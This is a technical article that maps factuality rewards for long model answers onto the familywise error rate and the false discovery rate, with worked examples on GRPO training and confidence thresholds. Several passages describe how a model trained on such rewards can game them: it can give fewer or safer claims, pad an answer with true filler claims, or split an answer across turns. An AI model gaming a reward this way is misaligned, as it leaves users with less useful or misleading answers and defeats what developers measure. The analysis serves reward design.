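# Choosing an error-rate criterion for factuality rewards on long model outputs

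## How a long answer is scored, and the error rates that can be applied to it

A factuality reward is a number that rates how truthful a language model's answer is. Developers use such rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write the kinds of answers that received higher rewards. The reward is easy to set for a one-word answer, which is either right or wrong, but a long answer mixes true and false statements, so scoring it requires a rule for turning that mixture into a single number.

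If a biography makes 30 checkable statements, or claims, and three are false, an all-or-nothing reward gives it 0, because that reward is 1 for an answer with no false claims and 0 for any other. A fractional reward rises with the share of true claims, and its simplest form gives this biography 27/30, or 0.9. Thirty claims is an ordinary length. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports averages of between 26 and 41 single facts per biography for three commercial models.

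Statisticians face the same choice when they run many tests at once. They can limit the probability of making at least one error, called the familywise error rate, or the expected share of errors among their findings, called the false discovery rate.

### From text to a score

Scoring usually takes four steps. A language model extracts the claims from the answer, and a search system retrieves evidence for each claim. A verifier, usually another language model, judges each claim against its evidence. A formula then combines the verdicts into a score.

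Most of this work relies on three pipelines. FActScore (May 2023) splits a biography into short statements with one piece of information each and computes the percentage that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) covers topics beyond biographies, takes its evidence from Google Search, and adds steps that rewrite vague claims and decide whether a claim is worth checking. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, June 2024) extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, fiction and opinion. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 running the steps.

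The score depends on how much each claim contains. VeriScore keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim, which counts as supported only if the evidence backs every part of it. If the year were wrong, the sentence would score zero out of one, while a pipeline that split it into separate claims about founder, year and place would score it two out of three.

A verdict of "unsupported" doesn't necessarily mean that a claim is false. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against search results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, often because no search result mentioned some part of the claim. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore combines them with the inconclusive cases in one "unsupported" class, and a reward that uses VeriScore counts both as errors.

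*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite convention for its all-or-nothing reward. Its verifier checks the whole answer against the retrieved passages, without extracting claims. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise, so an inconclusive claim does not lower the reward. All-or-nothing rewards can thus differ greatly in strictness. Of the annotators' 320 claims, VeriScore's convention would count 45% as errors, while the contradiction test would count 2.8%.

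For the formulas, let $S$ be the number of supported claims in an answer and $V$ the number of other claims, which the reward treats as false. Precision is the supported share:

$$P = \frac{S}{S+V}$$

Precision ignores how much an answer covers. Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its FActScore by writing fewer facts. VeriScore therefore borrows a second quantity from SAFE, recall against a fixed number $K$, and takes the harmonic mean of the two:

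$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

If an answer has no supported claim, $F_1@K$ is 0. Song and colleagues set $K$ for each kind of question to the median number of claims in models' answers to that kind. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) arrive at 20 for biographies, while FactAlign, one of the training methods they reproduce, uses 100. The choice of $K$ can reverse a ranking, as these four invented answers show.

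| Answer | All-or-nothing | Precision | F1@20 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 true, 3 false | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 3 true, 27 false | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 20 true, 0 false | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 true, 0 false | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The all-or-nothing reward is 0 for both a biography that is 90% correct and one that is 10% correct. Precision separates those two but gives a perfect score to an answer that is a single safe sentence. F1@20 ranks the error-free 20-claim answer above the longer one with three errors, and F1@100 reverses that ranking.

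Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call $K$ "semi-arbitrary" and instead report the detail level, which is $S$. They also object that recall can exceed 1, although the cap in VeriScore's formula prevents this. Their objection to $K$ is harder to answer, because nobody knows how many claims a question deserves. Both $R_K$ and the detail level only count supported claims, so neither measures coverage, meaning how much of the information the question calls for appears in the answer. Twenty true statements about a politician's home town would get a perfect F1@20 whatever the question asked, and Amatya and colleagues criticise factuality metrics for crediting supported claims whether or not they are relevant to the prompt.

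### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several answers to one prompt, the pipeline scores them, and an update makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Scoring happens inside the training loop, so its speed matters. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

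Both Chen teams use GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the others in its group. If the $n$ answers to a prompt earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, answer $i$ has the advantage

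$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage depends entirely on an answer's value relative to other answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used groups of four and did not divide by the standard deviation. That division changes the size of the advantage but never its sign.

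The sign of the advantage can depend on the reward. Suppose the group has four biographies of 30 claims each, with 0, 3, 6 and 9 false claims. If the reward is precision, they score 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The mean is 0.85, so the biography with three errors is 0.05 above the mean and becomes more likely. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the mean is 0.25, so the same biography is 0.25 below the mean and becomes less likely. In both cases the advantage applies equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. The 27 true claims therefore become more or less likely together with the three false ones, and the model gets no direct signal about which claims were wrong.

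A second term holds the model back. Training maximises the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training began:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ give an answer, averaged over answers that $\pi$ writes. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues used 0.001 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.003 for one with 4 billion. Some GRPO variants drop the penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, drops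 it for simplicity and to save memory.

The KL penalty matters more for keeping answers detailed when the reward is all-or-nothing. A detailed answer and a sparse one both earn 1 if they are error-free, so the reward doesn't favour the detailed one. Only the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference model, can preserve the detail, and only to the extent that the reference model tended to write detailed answers.

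### The error rates, for tests and for claims

The definitions come from hypothesis testing. A null hypothesis typically states no effect, such as that a new drug works no better than the old one. Rejecting it means claiming a discovery, and rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false discovery. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) sorts the outcomes of $m$ tests into four counts, each with a counterpart in a long answer.

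| Count | In hypothesis testing | In a long answer |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | true null hypotheses that the test rejects | false claims in the answer |
| $S$ | false null hypotheses that the test rejects | true claims in the answer |
| $T$ | false null hypotheses that the test fails to reject | true claims the model could have made but left out |
| $U$ | true null hypotheses that the test fails to reject | false claims the model could have made but left out |

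The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false discovery:

$$\text{FWER} = \Pr(V \geq 1)$$

The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of errors among the discoveries actually made. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value:

$$\text{FDP} = \frac{V}{\max(V+S,\,1)}, \qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}[\text{FDP}]$$

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) writes out the maximum in the denominator, which sets the proportion to 0 when there are no discoveries. Power is the expected share of real effects that the tests detect, $\mathbb{E}[S/(S+T)]$.

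For claims, the "family" is one answer. FWER is the probability that an answer contains at least one false claim, FDP is the fraction of an answer's claims that are false, and FDR is the average FDP over answers. The biography with three errors in 30 claims has an FDP of 0.1. Power is the fraction of the true claims a model could have made that it did make. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) define the corresponding losses for medical answers. One loss equals 1 if any retained claim is false, and the other equals the fraction of retained claims that are false, which is one minus precision.

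Averaged over answers, the opening example's all-or-nothing reward therefore equals $1 - \text{FWER}$, and its precision reward equals $1 - \text{FDR}$. These equalities do not always hold for an answer that makes no claims. By the statistical convention, such an answer has no false discoveries and a perfect score, and Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward gives 1 for "I don't know". But Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compute precision as $S/(S+V+1)$ to avoid dividing by zero, so an empty answer gets 0 on that term.

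FDR never exceeds FWER. The false share of an answer is 0 when $V = 0$ and at most 1 otherwise, so it never exceeds an indicator that equals 1 when $V \geq 1$ and 0 otherwise. Taking expectations gives the result. *Most Powerful Test with Exact Family-Wise Error Rate Control* (2025) states this as a lemma, which implies that any procedure that keeps FWER below some level also keeps FDR below it. But keeping FDR below a level does not keep FWER below it, as two models that always make ten claims per answer can show. If one model makes exactly one false claim in every answer, its FDR is 10% and its FWER is 100%. If the other makes no false claims in nine answers out of ten and ten false claims in the tenth, its FDR and FWER are both 10%.

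Real systems show a milder version of this. A chart in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the percentage of incorrect claims and the percentage of responses with a major incorrect claim for four models. GPT-4o had a slightly higher percentage of incorrect claims than o3, 12.9% against 12.7%, but fewer of its responses contained a major incorrect claim, 20.6% against 22.0%. The two criteria therefore rank these models in opposite order, though by small margins. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses contained a major incorrect claim. At about seven and a half claims per response, 4.5% is roughly one incorrect claim in every three responses, so either the errors were concentrated in a few responses or most of them were minor. The response-level figure excludes minor errors, so it is lower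 than a true FWER would be.

### Where the analogy is loose

Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the hypotheses are "known in advance". One of their examples is a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients, where the relevant family has 15 comparisons. A researcher who rejects fewer of the 15 loses power, and the loss is easy to see because the number of comparisons is fixed. A language model generates its own claims, so it can lower both error rates by making fewer claims or safer ones, and there is no fixed total to show how much it left out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe this shortcut, noting that a single correct fact is far easier to produce than 50 facts without an error, though both have perfect precision.

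Nobody can compute the power of a freely written answer, because $T$ has no definite value. Researchers instead use the detail level, or they study filtering, where a first draft supplies the list of claims. Prinster and colleagues measure the share of the draft's true claims that survive the filter. If a filter cuts the 30-claim biography to 20 claims, all true, it has kept 20 of the 27 true claims, or 74%.

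The number of claims depends partly on the extractor. Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned a statement about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the verifier accepts all four, the answer's false discovery proportion falls although the answer contains no more information. The extra claims don't change whether the answer contains any false claims, so FDR is more vulnerable to this kind of padding than FWER.

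Each test also produces a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as the actual data if the null hypothesis were true. Standard procedures use p-values to guarantee limits on error rates. In the heart-attack trial, the Bonferroni method holds FWER at 5% by rejecting only hypotheses with p-values up to 0.05/15, or 0.0033, which gives three rejections. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest is at most $0.05\,i/15$, and rejects the hypotheses with the $i$ smallest p-values. Here $i$ is 4, because the fourth-smallest p-value, for lower mortality, is 0.0095 against a limit of 0.0133 and no later p-value meets its limit. Holding FDR at 5% therefore yields four discoveries.

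A language model usually has no equivalent of a p-value. It can attach a confidence score to a claim, but no theory predicts how high false claims will score. Benjamini and Hochberg's proof of their guarantee also assumes that tests are independent, whereas claims in one answer depend on each other. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less often correct and suggested that earlier errors lead to later ones. Instead of p-values, Prinster and colleagues use calibration data, which are answers whose claims are already labeled true or false. They choose a confidence threshold using 70% of their medical questions and test it on the rest. Their guarantee holds on average over questions, but not for any particular one.

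A statistician testing hypotheses never observes $V$, and Benjamini and Hochberg show that no procedure can control the false discovery proportion in every experiment, only its expectation. During training, however, a verifier estimates $V$ for each answer, and the reward can use that estimate directly.

Neither an all-or-nothing reward nor a fractional one can guarantee a particular error rate. A procedure that controls the FWER takes the target level, such as 5%, as an input, but these rewards have no such input. Training raises the expected reward subject to a KL penalty, and the resulting error rate depends on the model's knowledge, the prompts and $\beta$. Chen, Asai and colleagues cut the rate of incorrect claims in long answers by 39.3% with their all-or-nothing reward, but they could not have specified that figure beforehand. A developer who needs a particular rate has to measure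 it on new prompts after training, or add a calibrated filter to the finished model.

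## What statisticians dispute about the two error rates

Anyone who tests many hypotheses at the usual 5% level should expect false discoveries, even when there is nothing to find. The review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) calculates that the probability of at least one in 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 0.64. For 100 tests, Pawitan and Sjölander (2020) give 0.994 in *Dealing with multiple testing*. The same arithmetic applies to an answer with 20 claims that are each 95% likely to be true, if their errors are independent. Statisticians accept this arithmetic but disagree about whether to correct for multiple testing and, if so, which error rate to limit and which tests to count together.

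### Three procedures on the same ten p-values

The Bonferroni method rejects a null hypothesis when its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $m$ is the number of tests. If $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true, each true one has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of rejection, so the chance of rejecting any of them is at most $m_0\alpha/m$, which cannot exceed $\alpha$. This holds even if the tests are not independent.

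Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never makes fewer discoveries. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. When it reaches the first true null hypothesis, it has rejected at most $m-m_0$ others. The limit at that point is therefore at most $\alpha/m_0$, which is the Bonferroni limit for the true null hypotheses alone.

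The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the FDR instead, sets a threshold of $i\alpha/m$ for the $i$-th smallest p-value. These are the thresholds for ten invented p-values, with $\alpha$ at 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
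| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni gives two discoveries, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg six, compared with seven without correction. The fifth p-value exceeds its own Benjamini–Hochberg limit but still counts as a discovery because the sixth is within its limit.

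Controlling either error rate can also lead to the same discoveries. Pawitan and Sjölander list ten p-values from a cancer drug trial, the smallest being 0.007, 0.013 and 0.091. At 5%, Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg all make no discoveries. At 10%, Bonferroni and Holm make one and Benjamini–Hochberg makes two.

Dependence between tests can even reverse the order. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works when tests are independent or positively related, while a stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, works under any dependence. With ten tests, the stricter version divides every Benjamini–Hochberg limit by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{10}$, or about 2.93. In the invented example, it would allow only two discoveries, one fewer than Holm.

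The pattern in these limits also applies to long answers, even without p-values. Bonferroni makes every discovery harder as the number of tests grows, while Benjamini–Hochberg lets weaker results count as discoveries when there are enough strong ones, just as a precision reward lets many certain claims make up for a doubtful one.

### Whether strictness costs too much

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed the FDR partly because familywise procedures miss many real effects. In one of their simulations, where all 32 hypotheses tested were real effects of four different sizes, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and their procedure detected 65%. With four hypotheses, two of them real effects, Bonferroni detected 62% and their procedure 70%. The advantage grew with the number of tests and the number of real effects.

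This argument carries over well to a capable model. If nine in ten of the claims it could make are true, controlling the FWER sacrifices the most power. At the other extreme, when every null hypothesis is true, any discovery is false, so the FDR equals the FWER. An example is a request for the biography of a person who never existed, since every biographical claim would be false.

Benjamini and Hochberg also assume that an error does less harm when it is one of many discoveries. This assumption is less plausible for a model's answers. If a biography falsely reports a criminal conviction, 29 true claims around it do little to reduce the damage.

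Some researchers object to any correction. Rothman (1990) argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* that reducing false positives makes researchers miss more real associations. In Rothman's view, routine correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas empirical research presumes that nature follows regular laws. Rothman therefore concluded that scientists should explore leads even though some will turn out to be wrong.

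Andrew Frane, in the *Journal of Modern Applied Statistical Methods*, replied to the objection about the universal null hypothesis. Bonferroni's guarantee holds even if only some of the null hypotheses are true, so a researcher who uses it need not believe that chance explains everything. This answers the logical objection, but the correction still makes researchers miss some real findings.

Frane also discusses another critic's comparison, in which a doctor orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal. Frane objects that this describes a single overall test, whereas Bonferroni gives a result for each hypothesis. The comparison does fit the all-or-nothing reward, because a reward of 0 doesn't show which claims were false or how many.

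For a language model, Rothman's policy would mean holding each claim to the same standard of confidence however many others the answer contains. As in statistics, a stricter standard would lose true claims. Whether the point about leads also applies depends on what the reader does next. Pawitan and Sjölander observe that scientists can live with provisional findings, while the public dislikes being misled and may lack patience with results that later change. A researcher who wants ideas to test can likewise work with claims that may prove wrong, but a user who asks about a medicine would not want to be misled.

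There is also a reason to treat the two kinds of error differently. Hemerik (2026) notes in *Multiple Testing* that a missed effect is in a sense not an error, because the researcher makes no claim. Omitting a true claim from an answer likewise adds no falsehood, but it can mislead, as when a list of a drug's side effects leaves out the dangerous one.

### When one false result spoils the conclusion

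Benjamini and Hochberg argued that FWER control matters when one wrong result is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong, which gives a way to choose between the criteria. Their example is a trial that compares several new treatments with a standard one, where the researchers pick a single winner from those that appear better. If one of the apparent improvements is false, they may pick that treatment.

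Their main contrasting case is a trial that compares one treatment with a control on many outcomes (endpoints). The treatment can be better overall even if one of the apparent benefits is false. They also recommend the FDR when each result leads to a separate decision, such as which treatment to use in each subgroup of patients, and when researchers screen many chemicals for candidates to study further.

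Drug regulators have been less willing to relax the criterion. Benjamini and Hochberg mention that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made familywise procedures mandatory. Pawitan and Sjölander quote the FDA's E9 guidance on clinical trials, which says that with multiple comparisons "adjustment should always be considered". It requires the analysis plan to describe the adjustment or explain why none is necessary. Such a trial usually comes at the end of the research, and a false positive can cause enormous human harm and financial loss.

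Genomic screening comes much earlier. In *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, Goeman and Solari (2011) describe experiments that test thousands of molecular markers, chosen as a convenient and exhaustive set. Researchers then check the discoveries in independent validation experiments, which should remove false positives. They can therefore tolerate some, but want to avoid spending too much on false leads.

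Even so, the field of research doesn't determine which error rate to use. Genome-wide association studies, which look for links between common genetic variants and traits, are also screening exercises, yet they use a Bonferroni threshold of $5\times10^{-8}$, or 0.05 divided by a million. Pawitan and Sjölander trace this to the preceding decades, when geneticists tested candidate genes one at a time and wasted much effort trying to replicate false leads. There were too many leads, so missing some real ones seemed acceptable.

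The test also applies to answers if one asks how the reader will use the claims. One false step can ruin a chain of reasoning, but one wrong entry in a list of museums to consider visiting leaves the others usable. An error in a biography can ruin it for a reader who plans to publish every detail, but leave the rest usable for one who wants a general impression.

Many readers fall between these cases. Suppose a reader relies on $k$ claims picked at random from an answer with $S$ true and $V$ false ones. The probability that at least one of them is false is

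$$1-\binom{S}{k}\bigg/\binom{S+V}{k}$$

For a biography with 27 true and three false claims, the chance that $k$ claims drawn at random include at least one false claim is 10% for $k=1$, 43% for $k=5$, 72% for $k=10$ and 100% for $k=30$. With $k=1$, this chance is the false discovery proportion, whose average over answers is the FDR. With $k=S+V$, the total number of claims, it is 1 if the answer contains any false claim and 0 otherwise, and its average over answers is the FWER.

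However, even when results are used separately, the FDR is not satisfactory for everyone affected. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (Liu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select patients who are likely to benefit from a treatment. One case is early-stage lung cancer, where some patients may do better with a smaller operation than with the removal of a whole lobe. The procedure limits the expected share of wrong selections. That is useful to a clinic, but a wrongly selected patient gains nothing from the correct choices for others. A user who acts on the one false claim in an answer is in the same position.

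### Averages, trimmed lists and padded lists

The FDR is an average, and a particular experiment can be much worse. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, point out that researchers often want an assurance about the data they have, such as a 90% chance that fewer than 20% of their discoveries are false. Knowing that the FDR is at most 10% doesn't provide it. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean, gives only

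$$\Pr(\text{FDP}\ge c)\le\frac{\text{FDR}}{c}$$

With an FDR of 10%, up to half of all experiments could have a false discovery proportion of 20% or more. Genovese and Wasserman (2006), among others, developed methods that limit the proportion itself.

This objection applies at least as strongly to answers, because a user sees one answer, not the average. With an FDR of 10%, up to one answer in five could be at least half false. Such answers are more common when one error leads to others than when errors are independent. A training reward can counter this by penalising very bad answers more heavily.

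FDR control can also fail when researchers report only some of their discoveries. Goeman and Solari cite a 2001 proof by Finner and Roters that selecting a subset of the discoveries can push the FDR above its target. For example, a researcher who drops the obvious discoveries and keeps the surprising ones may keep most of the errors. FWER control still holds for any subset, because removing discoveries cannot introduce a false one.

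A researcher can cheat by adding well-known effects to the list of tests and then leaving them out of the reported results. Suppose a researcher is interested in ten hypotheses, and all ten null hypotheses are true. If the tests are independent, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% makes at least one false discovery in 5% of such experiments. The researcher now adds 90 well-known effects with p-values close to zero. The smallest of the ten original p-values moves to rank 91 out of 100, and its limit rises from 0.005 to $0.05\times91/100$, or 0.0455. The chance that at least one of the ten falls below that limit is $1-0.9545^{10}$, or about 37%.

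The FDR for the full list is only 0.5%, because the 90 true discoveries far outnumber the occasional false one. But if the researcher leaves the well-known effects out of the report, every remaining discovery is false, and 37% of experiments have at least one. Under Bonferroni, the padding would make discoveries harder to obtain, because it would lower the limit for each test from 0.005 to 0.0005.

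Both problems carry over to claims. The biography with three errors in 30 claims might consist of five doubtful claims, three of them false, and 25 safe ones. The safe claims raise its precision from 0.4 to 0.9 without removing any errors. A model can easily pad its output with filler claims, which are true but don't help answer the question. Readers trim the output when they skip familiar facts and remember surprising ones, which may well be the doubtful ones.

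Goeman, de Heide and Solari (2025), in *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control*, deal with trimming by defining a stronger criterion. It covers a whole collection $\mathcal{R}$ of lists, from which the researcher may choose after seeing the data:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\text{FDP}(R)\right]\le\alpha$$

They show that some procedures can meet this criterion for many lists at once without a stricter $\alpha$. If the collection includes each discovery as its own list, the maximum is 1 whenever any discovery is false, so the left-hand side equals the FWER.

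This qualifies the advice to use the FDR when readers use an answer's claims separately. The FDR describes the risk to a reader who takes one claim at random. The risk can be higher for readers who choose which claim to quote, perhaps because it is the most striking. A developer who wants to protect them whichever claim they choose needs the familywise criterion.

### What counts as one family

Every correction depends on which tests are grouped into a family. Pawitan and Sjölander ask whether the family should be all tests that concern one biological process or all tests in one paper. If the family is all tests in one paper, researchers can avoid the correction by splitting their results into several papers. Genome-wide studies are inconsistent, since they correct for a million variants but usually not for the number of traits.

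Benjamini and Hochberg divide the hypotheses in their heart-attack trial into four families of 11, 8, 6 and 15. In the family of 15, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0033, which gives three discoveries. If all 40 hypotheses formed one family, the limit would fall to 0.00125, and one of those discoveries, with a p-value of 0.0019, would no longer qualify. Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, argues that researchers' freedom to choose the family, the error rate and the method makes strong control hard to achieve in practice.

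In the cancer trial, the smallest p-value, 0.007, belongs to the Karnofsky index, a measure of how well patients function. With ten tests, the Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07, which is not significant. If the researchers had declared the index their primary interest beforehand, they would have needed no correction. Pawitan and Sjölander then imagine that a second group, which studies only this index, asks for that part of the data. That group could reasonably report the same result as significant. This puzzle arises because the p-value serves both as a measure of evidence in one dataset and as an error rate over imagined repetitions, which depend on what the researchers intended to test.

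This puzzle mostly disappears for claims, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on what else the model was going to write. There is still the practical question of which claims a reader relies on together.

Statisticians also disagree about what familywise control allows a researcher to conclude. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that a familywise error rate for a joint null hypothesis supports a decision only about that joint hypothesis. Goeman, in a 2022 reply to Rubin's earlier work, argued that strong control also supports conclusions about each hypothesis and each smaller group of hypotheses. Goeman's reasoning holds for answers, because if every claim in an answer is true, every claim in each of its paragraphs is also true. Limiting the familywise rate for a large family therefore limits it for every smaller family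 inside it.

The reverse does not hold, so the criterion's strictness depends on whether the family is a paragraph, an answer or a conversation. Suppose the 30-claim biography has five paragraphs of six claims each. If the answer is the family, its three errors reduce the all-or-nothing reward to 0. If each paragraph is a family, the average reward is 0.8 when all three errors are in one paragraph and 0.4 when they are in three different ones. If the conversation is the family, the risk of error adds up across answers. Ten independent answers, each with a 5% chance of containing a false claim, have a 40% chance of containing at least one between them.

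The FDR also depends on the family, though not in a consistent direction. If a conversation has two answers, one whose only claim is false and one with 29 true claims, the average false share per answer is 50%, but the false share of the whole conversation is 3.3%.

The natural family is the set of claims that must all be true for the reader's decision to be sound. In a list of unrelated facts, the family may be a single entry, while in a medication plan it is the whole answer. When a user and a model spend an hour designing an experiment, the family may be the whole conversation, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

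Training methods that score each answer separately treat each answer as a separate family of claims by default. A model can exploit this in a way similar to splitting a paper. It can make a few safe claims, offer to continue, and spread over five turns what it would otherwise have written in one. Each turn is then more likely to earn the all-or-nothing reward, but a user who goes through all five still reads just as many false claims.

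## How sure a model must be before it states a claim under each reward

Besides splitting an answer over several turns, a model can adapt to its reward by being selective about which claims it makes. Suppose it has a list of candidate claims and an accurate probability that each is true. The confidence threshold is the probability above which adding a claim raises the expected reward. If an answer already has ten claims that are each 99% likely to be true, the threshold for an eleventh is 99% under a precision reward, 91% under one version of the all-or-nothing reward and 20% under F1@40.

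The derivations below are original except where a source is cited. They assume that the model's probabilities are correct, that claims are true or false independently of each other, and that the verifier makes no mistakes. Let $n$ be the number of claims already in the answer, $p_1,\dots,p_n$ their probabilities of being true, and $p$ the probability that the next candidate claim is true. The expected number of supported claims is then $\mathbb{E}[S]=p_1+\dots+p_n$.

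### Rewards for clean answers

The expected all-or-nothing reward is the probability that every claim is true, $p_1p_2\cdots p_n$. Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being true multiplies this by $p$, so any claim that is less than certain lowers the expected reward. If an empty answer counts as error-free, it gets the maximum reward of 1. If the answer must contain at least one claim, the model does best by stating only the claim it is most sure of. One claim at 99% gets 0.99 on average, while ten such claims get 0.904.

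A developer who wants detail could pay 1 per claim, so that a clean answer with $n$ claims earns $n$ and any other answer earns 0. Another claim then raises the expected reward if

$$(n+1)\,p\,(p_1\cdots p_n) > n\,(p_1\cdots p_n), \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The confidence a model needs before adding another claim is 50% after one claim, 91% after 10, 97% after 30 and 98% after 50. An eleventh claim risks the reward for the first ten to gain the reward for one more, so the odds that it is true must be better than ten to one.

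This reward does not keep the familywise error rate low, even though it looks strict. A model with many claims that are each 99% likely to be correct should state 99 of them, which leaves only a 37% chance that the answer contains no errors. If each claim is 90% likely to be correct, it should state nine, with a 39% chance of no errors. In both cases the best answer is more likely than not to contain an error, because the larger reward for a longer answer makes up for the higher risk.

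Dependence between claims matters for these two rewards because the relevant $p$ is the probability that the new claim is true if all the others are. Once a biography says that someone was born in Lyon, adding that they were born in France carries no further risk and raises the reward by 1. Rewarding each claim therefore encourages restatement. The thresholds for the other rewards depend only on averages, so they hold even when errors cluster.

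### Precision, with and without smoothing

The expected precision of an answer is the average of its claims' probabilities. A new claim raises this average only if its probability $p$ is above the current average. If a model starts with its most probable claim, adding equally probable claims leaves the expected reward unchanged, and adding a less probable one lowers it. The best answer under pure precision can therefore be as short as the best answer under the all-or-nothing reward.

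The two rewards differ much more in how large the loss is. Adding a 90% claim to ten 99% claims lowers expected precision from 0.990 to 0.982, but it lowers the all-or-nothing reward from 0.904 to 0.814, about eleven times as much. Any other part of the training objective that favours detail can easily outweigh the smaller loss. If the reward is precision plus a bonus $b$ for each claim, the threshold becomes

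$$p>\bar p-b\,(n+1)$$

where $\bar p$ is the current average. With a bonus of 0.01 and an average of 0.99, the threshold is 88% after 10 claims and 48% after 50. The bonus stays the same while each claim's effect on the average shrinks, so long answers leave more and more room for guesses.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a smoothed version of precision, $S/(n+1)$, which scores every answer as if it had one extra false claim. Here a new claim helps if

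$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[S]+p}{n+2}>\frac{\mathbb{E}[S]}{n+1}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{\mathbb{E}[S]}{n+1}$$

The threshold is always below the average confidence of the claims already made, so adding another claim of average confidence always raises the reward. If every claim has 99% confidence, the reward is 0.495 for one claim, 0.90 for ten and 0.97 for fifty. Amatya and colleagues point out that this term therefore favours longer answers at the same precision, even when the reward has no separate bonus for detail. The effect shrinks as the answer gets longer. If the average is 90%, the threshold is 45% after one claim, 82% after 10 and 88% after 50.

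Benjamini and Hochberg also considered adding 1 to the denominator of the ratio of expected false discoveries to expected discoveries, and called it "somewhat artificial". The extra 1 would make short lists look better in their ratio, because its numerator counts errors, but it makes short lists look worse when the numerator counts supported claims.

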